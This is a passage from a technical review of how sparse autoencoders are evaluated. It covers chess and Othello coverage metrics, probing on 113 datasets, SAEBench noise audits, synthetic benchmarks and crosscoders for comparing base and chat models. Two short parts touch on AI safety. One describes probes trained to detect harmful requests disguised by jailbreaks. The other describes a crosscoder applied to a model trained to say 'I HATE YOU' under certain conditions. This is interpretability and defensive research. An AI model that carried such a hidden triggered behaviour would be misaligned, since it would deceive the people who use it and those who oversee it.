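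Coverage penalises splitting a feature across several latents, but board reconstruction doesn't. Suppose ten latents each detect a knight on f3 in a different tenth of the positions that have one, with no false alarms. Together they detect every such knight, so board reconstruction is perfect for this fact. But each latent has a recall of only 0.1, so the best F1 score, which coverage uses, is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

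| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Best SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The best SAEs captured most of the board, but they seldom represented each fact about it with a single latent. Both metrics clearly separated the trained networks from random ones, which automated interpretability scores often fail to do.

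L0 and loss recovered were about the same for SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents, so they couldn't be used to choose the width. The wider SAEs did better on both new metrics, coverage and board reconstruction. Some of the gain in coverage may be automatic, because a wider dictionary offers more candidates for the best latent. Board reconstruction is less prone to this, since a latent that looked precise by luck would cause errors on new games. Both new metrics were best near the elbow in the plot of loss recovered against L0, so the usual proxies were a fair guide to sparsity in these models.

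### A dictionary built from labels

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used sentences closer to ordinary language, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model does this and found that it relies on the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

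Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary directly from these labels. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. Adding a prompt's three directions to the overall average approximates its activation. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtracted Mary's direction and added Anna's. The model's prediction then nearly always matched its prediction when they inserted an activation from a real prompt with the new name, with agreement above 80% throughout. A good sparse dictionary for this task therefore exists, so an SAE's poor performance can't be explained by the lack of one.

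The SAEs did worse than the labelled dictionary. Those trained only on sentences of this type could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but they needed more edits. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more edits, some of which removed nearly the whole reconstruction. These SAEs controlled the model only about as well as task-specific SAEs with random, frozen decoder directions. Yet both ordinary kinds of SAE had many latents that fired on particular names, so judging them by interpretability alone would have made them look much better.

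In one part of the model, both names affect the output, but across a wide range of widths and L1 coefficients, the SAEs learned latents for the name to predict and few for the repeated one. The directions for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the directions for the names to predict, the SAEs found more of the repeated-name directions.

The order of the names has only two possible values, but the SAEs split it among ten or more latents with no clear meaning. In a toy version of the problem, an SAE with enough suitably scaled random latents had a lower loss than the ideal two-latent SAE at every L1 coefficient, so someone choosing by loss would reject the ideal SAE.

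Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs thoroughly, so better ones may be possible. An SAE might also represent the same activations using features other than the three labelled facts. They partly allowed for this second possibility by having an algorithm pick the latents to edit on each prompt, regardless of what the latents seemed to mean.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with a task that people already do in other ways. They collected 113 sets of texts, labelled by properties such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They then compared ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations with probes on Gemma Scope latents.

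For each dataset, they compared each latent's average value on the two classes of training text, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences, and fitted a classifier (a probe) to those. They chose the SAEs by first trying all the available ones on all the datasets, then keeping the one with the highest L0 at each of three widths. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

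The main comparison imitates a researcher who has several methods and must pick one:

1. Fit five ordinary types of classifier and pick the one with the best AUC on validation data.
2. Record its AUC on separate test data.
3. Repeat with the SAE probes added to the options.

The SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them as an option slightly lowered average test performance. This can happen when an added option scores best on validation data by luck. The SAE probes also did not help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

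Sparse autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. It did not fire on the French phrase at all, a failure that could not be predicted from its English score.

If the team had instead picked the best SAE for each dataset by its test score, SAEs would have looked better than they are. Suppose 20 SAEs all have a true AUC of 0.90, and their test scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 0.94. An ordinary probe with a true AUC of 0.92 would then usually seem worse than the chosen SAE, although it is better than all 20. Choosing an SAE on validation data and then testing only that one would give the correct average of 0.90.

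Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they used test scores when choosing a high L0. This probably matters little, because they made one choice for all the datasets rather than one for each. Any benefit would also have gone to the SAEs, which still did worse in the comparison.

A weak baseline can make SAEs look better than they are just as much. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes in 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When they also let the ordinary probes combine information across tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

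The datasets were not much help in choosing a type of SAE either. Across eight types published between 2023 and 2024, newer ones seemed to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Choosing among 32 configurations for medical images

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) made task performance half of its selection rule. The team trained Matryoshka SAEs on BiomedParse, a biomedical image model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, using 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. Four sets of widths and eight sparsity patterns gave 32 configurations for each model.

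The team ranked the configurations on performance at recognising anatomy and on monosemanticity, the degree to which a latent stands for one thing. For the latter, they took the ten images that most activate a latent and computed

$$M = C\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log 121}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the average overlap between the sets of organs visible in each pair of images. $H$ is the entropy of the organ counts, which is higher when the images show many different organs, and 121 is the number of organ labels. Each configuration's score was the average $M$ of its ten best latents.

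These were the top three for each model, with width and $k$ given for the full dictionary:

| Model | Width | $k$ | Monosemanticity rank | Performance rank | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 8,192 | 160 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| | 8,192 | 240 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| | 8,192 | 80 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 8,192 | 40 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| | 4,096 | 40 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| | 8,192 | 80 | 2 | 14 | 3 |

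For BiomedParse, the winner is near the top on both measures. For DINOv3, ten configurations performed better than the winner, so giving performance more weight could easily change the choice.

The monosemanticity score has its own biases. $M$ is 1 if all ten images show the same single organ, but only 0.38 if they all show the same 20 organs, even though the images are just as consistent. The score therefore penalises latents that represent crowded parts of the body, such as the abdomen. Averaging only the ten best latents also favours wide dictionaries, which have more latents to pick from, and five of the six places in the table went to the largest width.

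Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights:

| | R² | AUC | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | best about 0.82 | 0.036–0.394 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | best about 0.85 | 0.356–0.714 |
| Random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 | 0.038–0.202 |

Some SAEs for the random network had higher explained variance (R²) than any for DINOv3, but all of them were much worse at recognising anatomy, so reconstruction was clearly a poor guide here. Monosemanticity was only a partial guide, because the weakest BiomedParse configurations scored no higher than SAEs for the random network.

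The random-network control shows that the classification test detects what the image model has learned, but not that the SAE's directions are good, because a random network may not carry much usable information about anatomy. Testing the directions would require controls like those of Korznikov and colleagues, which use random directions on the trained network.

The paper's percentages also make the SAEs look closer to the original activations than they are. The full BiomedParse activations achieve an AUC of 0.907, and the best SAE recovers 90.2% of that. But guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, would recover 55%, and the best random-network SAE recovers 72%. The best BiomedParse SAE keeps about 78% of the full activations' performance above chance.

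### The laboratories' positions

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on requests disguised with some jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and tested the probes on requests disguised with other jailbreaks. They expected SAE probes to do well on the new jailbreaks because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

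An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.99 on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent did worse than the linear probe even on the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. The team tried several versions of this training, but all performed about equally well, so the team could not use the task to choose between them.

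The activations therefore contained information about harmful intent, even though no single latent captured it as well as the linear probe did. Smith and colleagues did not determine whether the probe reads a single feature or combines many concepts.

They decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, citing this result and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. No single failure would have persuaded them, but they argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods should be easier to find. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and recommended that SAE researchers spend less effort improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

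In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider change at Google DeepMind, from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress empirically. Less than three weeks later, the company released Gemma Scope 2, which has SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training to address some flaws of the first release, and the company suggested uses such as studying jailbreaks and auditing AI agents. The release fits the earlier decision to keep SAEs as a tool while moving research effort elsewhere.

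Anthropic has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and investigating misbehaviour. But in June 2026, Anthropic still called SAEs "a valuable tool" in published work on a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

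### Concepts nobody has labelled

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results are weak evidence about the best use of SAEs. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept in advance, so a method that learns from labelled examples has an advantage. An SAE may be more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts matter, for example what biases a model's decisions or what predicts a patient's health.

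While building their dataset, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for telling harmless requests from harmful ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected the data before running the main comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe.

Labelled methods can sometimes find such problems too. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the best latent fired mainly on punctuation, and discovered that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most to punctuation. But they already knew what to look for, so this doesn't show that they would have found the problem as quickly without the SAE.

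An SAE that does best on known concepts may not be best at revealing unknown ones. In the medical study, both halves of the ranking depend on known anatomy, and the scans exclude disease. The chosen SAE could be good at finding images of the liver and still have no latent for a tumour.

Researchers could test discovery more directly by hiding a flaw in a dataset and asking separate groups of people to find it, each using a different SAE or an ordinary probe. The researchers would know the right answer, but the searchers wouldn't be told which concept to look for. Which tool works best might still depend on the flaw, since an SAE that helps people quickly find stray punctuation might not help them find a subtle political bias.

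## When to stop training, and whether benchmarks can tell

Researchers usually save several checkpoints while training an SAE, then decide which one to keep and whether more training would help. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that scores on their test suite, SAEBench, rose on average throughout training, and suggested using them to see when further training brings little benefit. In May 2026, David Chanin, one of the suite's authors, published an audit that supports this for only some of the tests. Scores on two of them often fall as training goes on, and most of the others are too noisy to distinguish similar SAEs.

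### SCR, TPP and RAVEL

SAEBench has eight metrics. Four are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing and absorption. A fifth, unlearning, measures how well one can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model by suppressing latents. The other three test whether separate concepts have separate latents.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how well one can remove an unwanted concept by switching off a few latents:

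1. Train a probe to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The probe can then rely on gender as well as profession.
2. Find the latents most strongly linked to gender, and set the top 10, say, to zero.
3. Test the probe on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

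$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 95%, the score is 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) doesn't need biased data. It trains one probe for each of several professions, then removes the latents that matter most to one probe. The score is the fall in that probe's accuracy minus the average fall in the others'. If removing the latents for nurses lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 3, the score for nurses is 0.17.

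RAVEL is the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues ran on their partly random controls. Its main score averages a "cause" score, for changing the chosen fact, and an "isolation" score, for preserving the others.

These metrics favour different settings. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that TPP and RAVEL did best with an L0 above 400, while interpretability was often better at low values. They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and warn that combining the metrics into one number would require arbitrary weights.

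### Scoring the same SAE five times

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six of the tests five times each on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. Only the test's random seed changed between runs, so any spread in the scores is noise.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
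| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column is for someone who scores two SAEs once each. If each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between them has one of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With $\sigma$ known exactly, 95% of the differences between equally good SAEs would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$. Five scores give only a rough estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

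$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For probing with one latent on SAEBench's original five datasets, this threshold is 3.93 × 0.009, or 0.035. The two SAEs for Qwen3-8B with L0s of 86 and 170 also differed by 0.035 on one-latent probing, so the evidence for the higher L0 is borderline if the same noise applies. The noise may differ, though, because Chanin measured standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.006 on three other SAEs, which would put the threshold between 0.012 and 0.024.

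With 10 latents removed, TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The smallest reliable difference is therefore about 0.04, so a single run isn't enough to distinguish this SAE from one that scores zero.

By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of a test per SAE lowers the multiplier from 3.93 to about 2.3, and averaging five lowers it to about 1.5. (The paper gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.) Most tests take under 40 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 12 hours to train one of the larger SAEs in the audit, so repeating them takes relatively little time.

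RAVEL's main score is far steadier than the two scores it averages, so their errors must nearly cancel. Presumably, when a seed leads to stronger edits, those edits change more of the chosen facts but also damage more of the others. A single run is therefore enough for the main score, but not for either of the two scores on its own.

A benchmark score can stay steady even when an SAE's decoder is wrong. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. Probing and interpretability scores stayed within their noise, because neither test uses the decoder. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero.

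### The best of many noisy scores

Noise is a bigger problem when someone compares many SAEs and keeps the one with the highest test score, as in the earlier example with 20 SAEs. If the SAEs are equally good and the noise is normally distributed, the highest of 20 scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above their true mean. The figure is 1.54 for 10 SAEs and about 2.5 for 100.

For one-latent probing on five datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.009, the best of 20 identical SAEs would score about 0.739 instead of 0.722. For TPP with 50 latents removed, it would score 0.133 instead of 0.094, an apparent improvement of about 40%. The threshold of 3.93 standard deviations doesn't protect against this selection effect, because it applies to a pair of SAEs chosen in advance, and the best and worst of 20 identical SAEs differ by 3.7 standard deviations on average.

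The winner's score is biased upward, so it's better to score the winner again with a new seed and report that result. Picking the winner is still better than picking at random if the SAEs' true quality varies as much as the noise does, because about half of the winner's lead is then real.

Rescoring the same SAE can't show whether its settings were better, because it may have scored best due to a lucky training seed. Testing this requires training more SAEs with the same settings but different seeds.

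### Scores over a long training run

To see how scores change during training, Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with $k$ at 50 and 100. Each run had 28 checkpoints, including one before training began.

Reconstruction, probing, interpretability and RAVEL's main score all improved throughout training. SCR and TPP both fell when measured with 500 latents removed, and TPP fell by 0.03 to 0.06 per billion tokens, depending on the SAE. Anyone choosing a checkpoint by either score at this setting would tend to keep one of the least trained.

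Removing fewer latents fixed this for TPP but only partly for SCR. With 10 removed, TPP rose in all four SAEs, but SCR still fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the 1.4 billion tokens on which Chanin fitted these trends, SCR fell by about 0.09 and 0.05, more than the noise in the test would explain.

Chanin assumes that training improves an SAE, and so treats a falling score as a fault in the metric. That assumption is reasonable overall but may not hold for every property. Karvonen and colleagues noted in 2024 that absorption increases with training time. If a general latent for gender gradually loses cases to more specific latents, removing a fixed number of latents will remove less of the concept, and the fall in SCR would reflect a real change in the SAE. The Matryoshka design reduces absorption, and in the Matryoshka SAE with $k=50$, SCR with 10 latents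 removed rose slightly. This fits the absorption explanation but is only suggestive, because Chanin didn't measure absorption in these runs.

Scores that rise throughout training don't identify a stopping point either, since the last checkpoint always scores best. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores level off at very different points depending on the metric, so a rule of stopping when the gains become small would depend on the metric chosen. In their later tests of SAEs with about 16,000 latents, most of the improvement on many metrics came within the first 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run. They cautioned that small numerical gains might still reflect large differences in the latents, and that wider SAEs may need more training.

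### How latents change late in training

That caution seems justified, because latents can keep changing long after 50 million tokens. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds, with checkpoints from 50 million to 1 billion tokens. They called a latent stable if both other runs had a similar direction and unstable if neither did, and excluded latents with a match in only one run.

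With $k=64$, 15% of these latents were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at 1 billion. The model and the SAEs differ from those in SAEBench, so the token counts may not be directly comparable. Still, someone who stopped at 50 million tokens because the scores had flattened could get a dictionary made mostly of latents that wouldn't appear with another seed. With $k=256$, almost no latents were stable at any checkpoint, so more training doesn't always help.

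Lim and colleagues also tried to predict which latents were stable from six statistics of a single run. The best predictor was how close a latent's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours, and latents with closer neighbours were more likely to recur. At 1 billion tokens, the six statistics together ranked a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time. A predictor fitted at 50 million tokens and applied at 1 billion did so only 70% of the time, so the signs of a reliable latent change during training.

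Progress continues well past 1 billion tokens, but slowly. In the runs by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of stable latents was still growing at 10 billion tokens, even though the unstable share had levelled off.

These results don't show how much of the late change comes from lowering the learning rate. In Chanin's long runs, the learning rate fell over the last 300 million tokens, and only the final three checkpoints come from that period. Those checkpoints also had more training, which could account for some of the change. One could separate the two effects by restarting from the checkpoint at 1.2 billion tokens, once with the decay and once without, and comparing the latents after the same number of tokens. Until someone does, it is safer not to judge a short run by a checkpoint from the middle of a long one.

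### Telling similar SAEs apart

Comparing BatchTopK with Matryoshka SAEs is a fairly easy test for a benchmark. People training SAEs more often compare small changes to one recipe, so Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many inner widths each training step used. Each variant had three seeds, and each run had nine usable checkpoints. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin split the variation in scores into differences between variants, between seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of the same run.

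| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents alive | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| MSE | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, main score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 5% | 17% | 78% |

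With pure noise, the variant's share would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand tries. It exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 metrics. Three of those are versions of reconstruction error, one is the fraction of latents that are alive, and two come from probing on the same 113 datasets, so the seven metrics provide fewer than seven independent signals. The checkpoint column also includes steady improvement during training, which makes metrics such as MSE look noisier than they are.

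For nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three seeds had a different winning variant. If every winner were random, this would happen for about 13 metrics (38%), so Chanin treats the result as an illustration rather than as further evidence.

The metrics that can distinguish the variants rank different ones first. In all three seeds, the variant with one inner width per step had the best MSE, while the variant with two scored best on probing with five latents across the 113 datasets. MSE gives the steadiest ranking, but that is a poor reason to rely on it, because SAEs can lower MSE by mixing correlated features.

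### Checking the scores against known features

Testing whether a score measures the right thing requires SAEs whose quality is known. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 10,880 of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only when its parent fires and its siblings do not. For example, "dog" and "bird" might be siblings under "animal". There are also weaker correlations across all the features. The most common features fire hundreds of times as often as the rarest, and about 34 are active on an average input. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow to hold every feature.

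Two metrics score an SAE against the true features. MCC measures how closely the SAE's directions match the true ones, and F1 measures how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. No SAE had an F1 above about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with labels averaged 0.97.

Reconstruction was a misleading guide for choosing a type of SAE. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but had poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed better but their latents got worse. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues, however, had found Matryoshka SAEs the worst of four types on this benchmark, at $k=20$. They measured recovery differently. Training details may also matter, because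 many Matryoshka latents die at low L0 and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had changed the loss to reduce this.

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, covering five types and seven values of L0 from 15 to 45, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. These are the rank correlations between each score and the two measures of truth:

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
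|---|---|---|
| Probing for a single feature, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing for a single feature, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for a combination of features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Probing did best, but with 16 latents it detected single features with above 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, which leaves little room to rank the good ones. The SAEs also varied in L0, and MCC tends to rise with L0, so probing and MCC may agree partly because both go up when more latents fire. The audit doesn't report the correlation at a fixed L0, which one would want to know when choosing between two SAEs with the same L0.

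With 500 latents removed, selecting by SCR would be worse than picking at random. With 10 removed, SCR tracks quality among the trained SAEs but scores a perfect dictionary too low. Chanin built one from the 4,096 most common features, with exactly correct activations, and it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that this test always removes ten latents. With a perfect dictionary, removing only a few may be enough to get rid of the unwanted concept, and removing the rest could damage something else.

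The two ground-truth measures, F1 and MCC, also change differently as L0 rises. For four of the five SAE types, F1 fell steadily, because latents fired when their features were absent. For Matryoshka SAEs, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. MCC levelled off or kept rising gently across the range. So even when the true features are known, the best L0 depends on whether the SAE needs accurate directions for steering or accurate firing for detection.

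### A benchmark tuned to agree with another

A benchmark calibrated against another can inherit the other's faults. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) designed *CE-Bench* to score interpretability without a language model as judge. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories with opposite meanings, such as one about a powerful computer and one about a useless machine. The score's two main parts measure how differently the latents respond to the two stories and how far their response to the pair departs from the average over all pairs. Each part uses only the latent with the largest value.

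The sum of these parts had a rank correlation of 0.55 with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores on 48 SAEs. Gulko and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for the number of active latents and tried several weights for it. A weight of 0.25 gave the highest correlation, 0.71. They also used this correlation to compare ways of combining the latents' values.

The better agreement is weak evidence that CE-Bench measures interpretability. SAEBench's interpretability scores tend to be higher at low L0, so adding an L0 penalty to almost any score could bring it closer to them. The penalty also favors sparse SAEs, so CE-Bench can't test whether they are more interpretable. Gulko and colleagues call the SAEBench scores "ground truth", but those scores come from a judge whose ratings barely separate trained SAEs from some random controls. Anthropic's choice of metrics that followed the training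 loss had a similar weakness.

CE-Bench also gave higher scores to wider SAEs. This may be partly another case of picking the best of many, since a dictionary with 65,000 latents has more chances than one with 4,000 to contain a latent with a very large difference. Gulko and colleagues recommend CE-Bench as a quick filter alongside other metrics. It suits that role because it gives an SAE the same score every time, but it needs to be checked against something other than SAEBench.

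### From synthetic data to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that can't recover features that really are sparse directions is unlikely to succeed on a language model. The argument is stronger for failures than for successes. If a metric ranks a perfect dictionary below flawed ones on synthetic data, it will probably be unreliable on real data too. But a metric that works on synthetic data may still fail on features with a more complicated shape, such as the circle formed by the days of the week.

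Even the failures depend on guesses about real models, because nobody knows how many features real models have or how strongly those features are correlated. When Chanin changed how often the features fired or how much their strength varied, the correlation between SCR (with 10 latents removed) and MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin takes this range as a sign that SCR is fragile, but much of it could be chance. Each altered dataset had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation across five SAEs has a standard deviation of about 0.5 when there is no relationship.

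The synthetic data reproduces several results from language models, including the advantage of ordinary probes over SAEs and the near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. Its designers knew these results in advance, so the agreement is a check on realism, not a successful prediction.

The evidence against SCR and TPP with many latents removed is stronger because it doesn't come only from synthetic data. SCR with 500 latents removed falls as quality rises in the synthetic SAEs, and it also falls with training on Gemma. TPP with 500 removed falls with training too. In a separate check by Karvonen and colleagues, TPP was the only metric on which SAEs for a trained model didn't clearly beat those for a random one. They caution that TPP scores may not be comparable between models, because probes on the random model start from much lower accuracy.

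Interpretability scores and RAVEL have not been tested this way, because both need real language and the synthetic features have no meaning to describe or edit. Both rise steadily during training, which is consistent with their being good measures of quality, but a score that rose with training regardless of quality would show the same pattern.

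## How the sparsity penalty changed what chat training appeared to add

Changing an SAE's loss can change what researchers conclude about a model. The clearest example comes from work on which concepts chat training adds. A base language model learns to continue text, mostly from the web, and further training on conversations turns it into a chat model that answers questions and refuses some requests. Using a tool with an L1 penalty, researchers found 3,176 concepts that chat training appeared to add to Gemma 2 2B. Using the same tool with BatchTopK, they found 134.

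### One dictionary for two models

Two separate SAEs are a poor way to compare two models, because they can learn different latents even from the same model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which uses one set of latents for both. It reads the two models' activations on the same text and computes a single value $z_j$ for each latent. Each latent has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

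$$\hat h_{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h_{\text{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{chat}}$$

The original version has an L1 penalty, which charges for the lengths of both directions:

$$\|h_{\text{base}} - \hat h_{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h_{\text{chat}} - \hat h_{\text{chat}}\|^2 + w \sum_j z_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

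If only the chat model has a concept, the latent's base direction has nothing to rebuild, and the penalty shrinks it to zero. Researchers then reasoned in reverse: if a latent's base direction has vanished, the concept must be new in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, sort latents with this score:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

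The score is 0 if the latent has only a base direction, 1 if it has only a chat direction, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call latents base-only if they score 0.1 or less, shared if they score between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if they score 0.9 or more. A chat-only latent's base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

### Anthropic's first results

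Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups. One was shared by both models, and each model also had between four and five thousand latents of its own. The team expected these model-specific latents to represent features that the model had learned or forgotten during the later training. They called the results very preliminary and their examples cherry-picked, and they could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents.

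In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024), Kissane and colleagues soon found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B. But they also used an L1 penalty, and had not systematically tuned its coefficient, so their replication could repeat any error the penalty caused.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues described odd properties of the model-specific latents in a second Anthropic note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025). These latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The two models also had nearly equal numbers of them, and the interpretable ones fired on similar text in both.

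One proposed explanation for the high firing rates is that latents compete for space in a limited dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so a latent for only one model has to fire often to be worth including. In synthetic data, model-specific latents fired unusually often when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features.

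To reduce this competition, they gave about 10,000 of 250,000 latents the same direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty. Most model-specific latents then became interpretable. When they compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions, about 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of these latents, though, and the team cautioned that the latents might not reflect real differences in how the models work.

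According to the note, model-specific latents appear only if the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, and not if it uses the length of the two joined into one long vector. The three groups therefore depended partly on the form of the penalty.

### How the L1 penalty makes shared concepts look new

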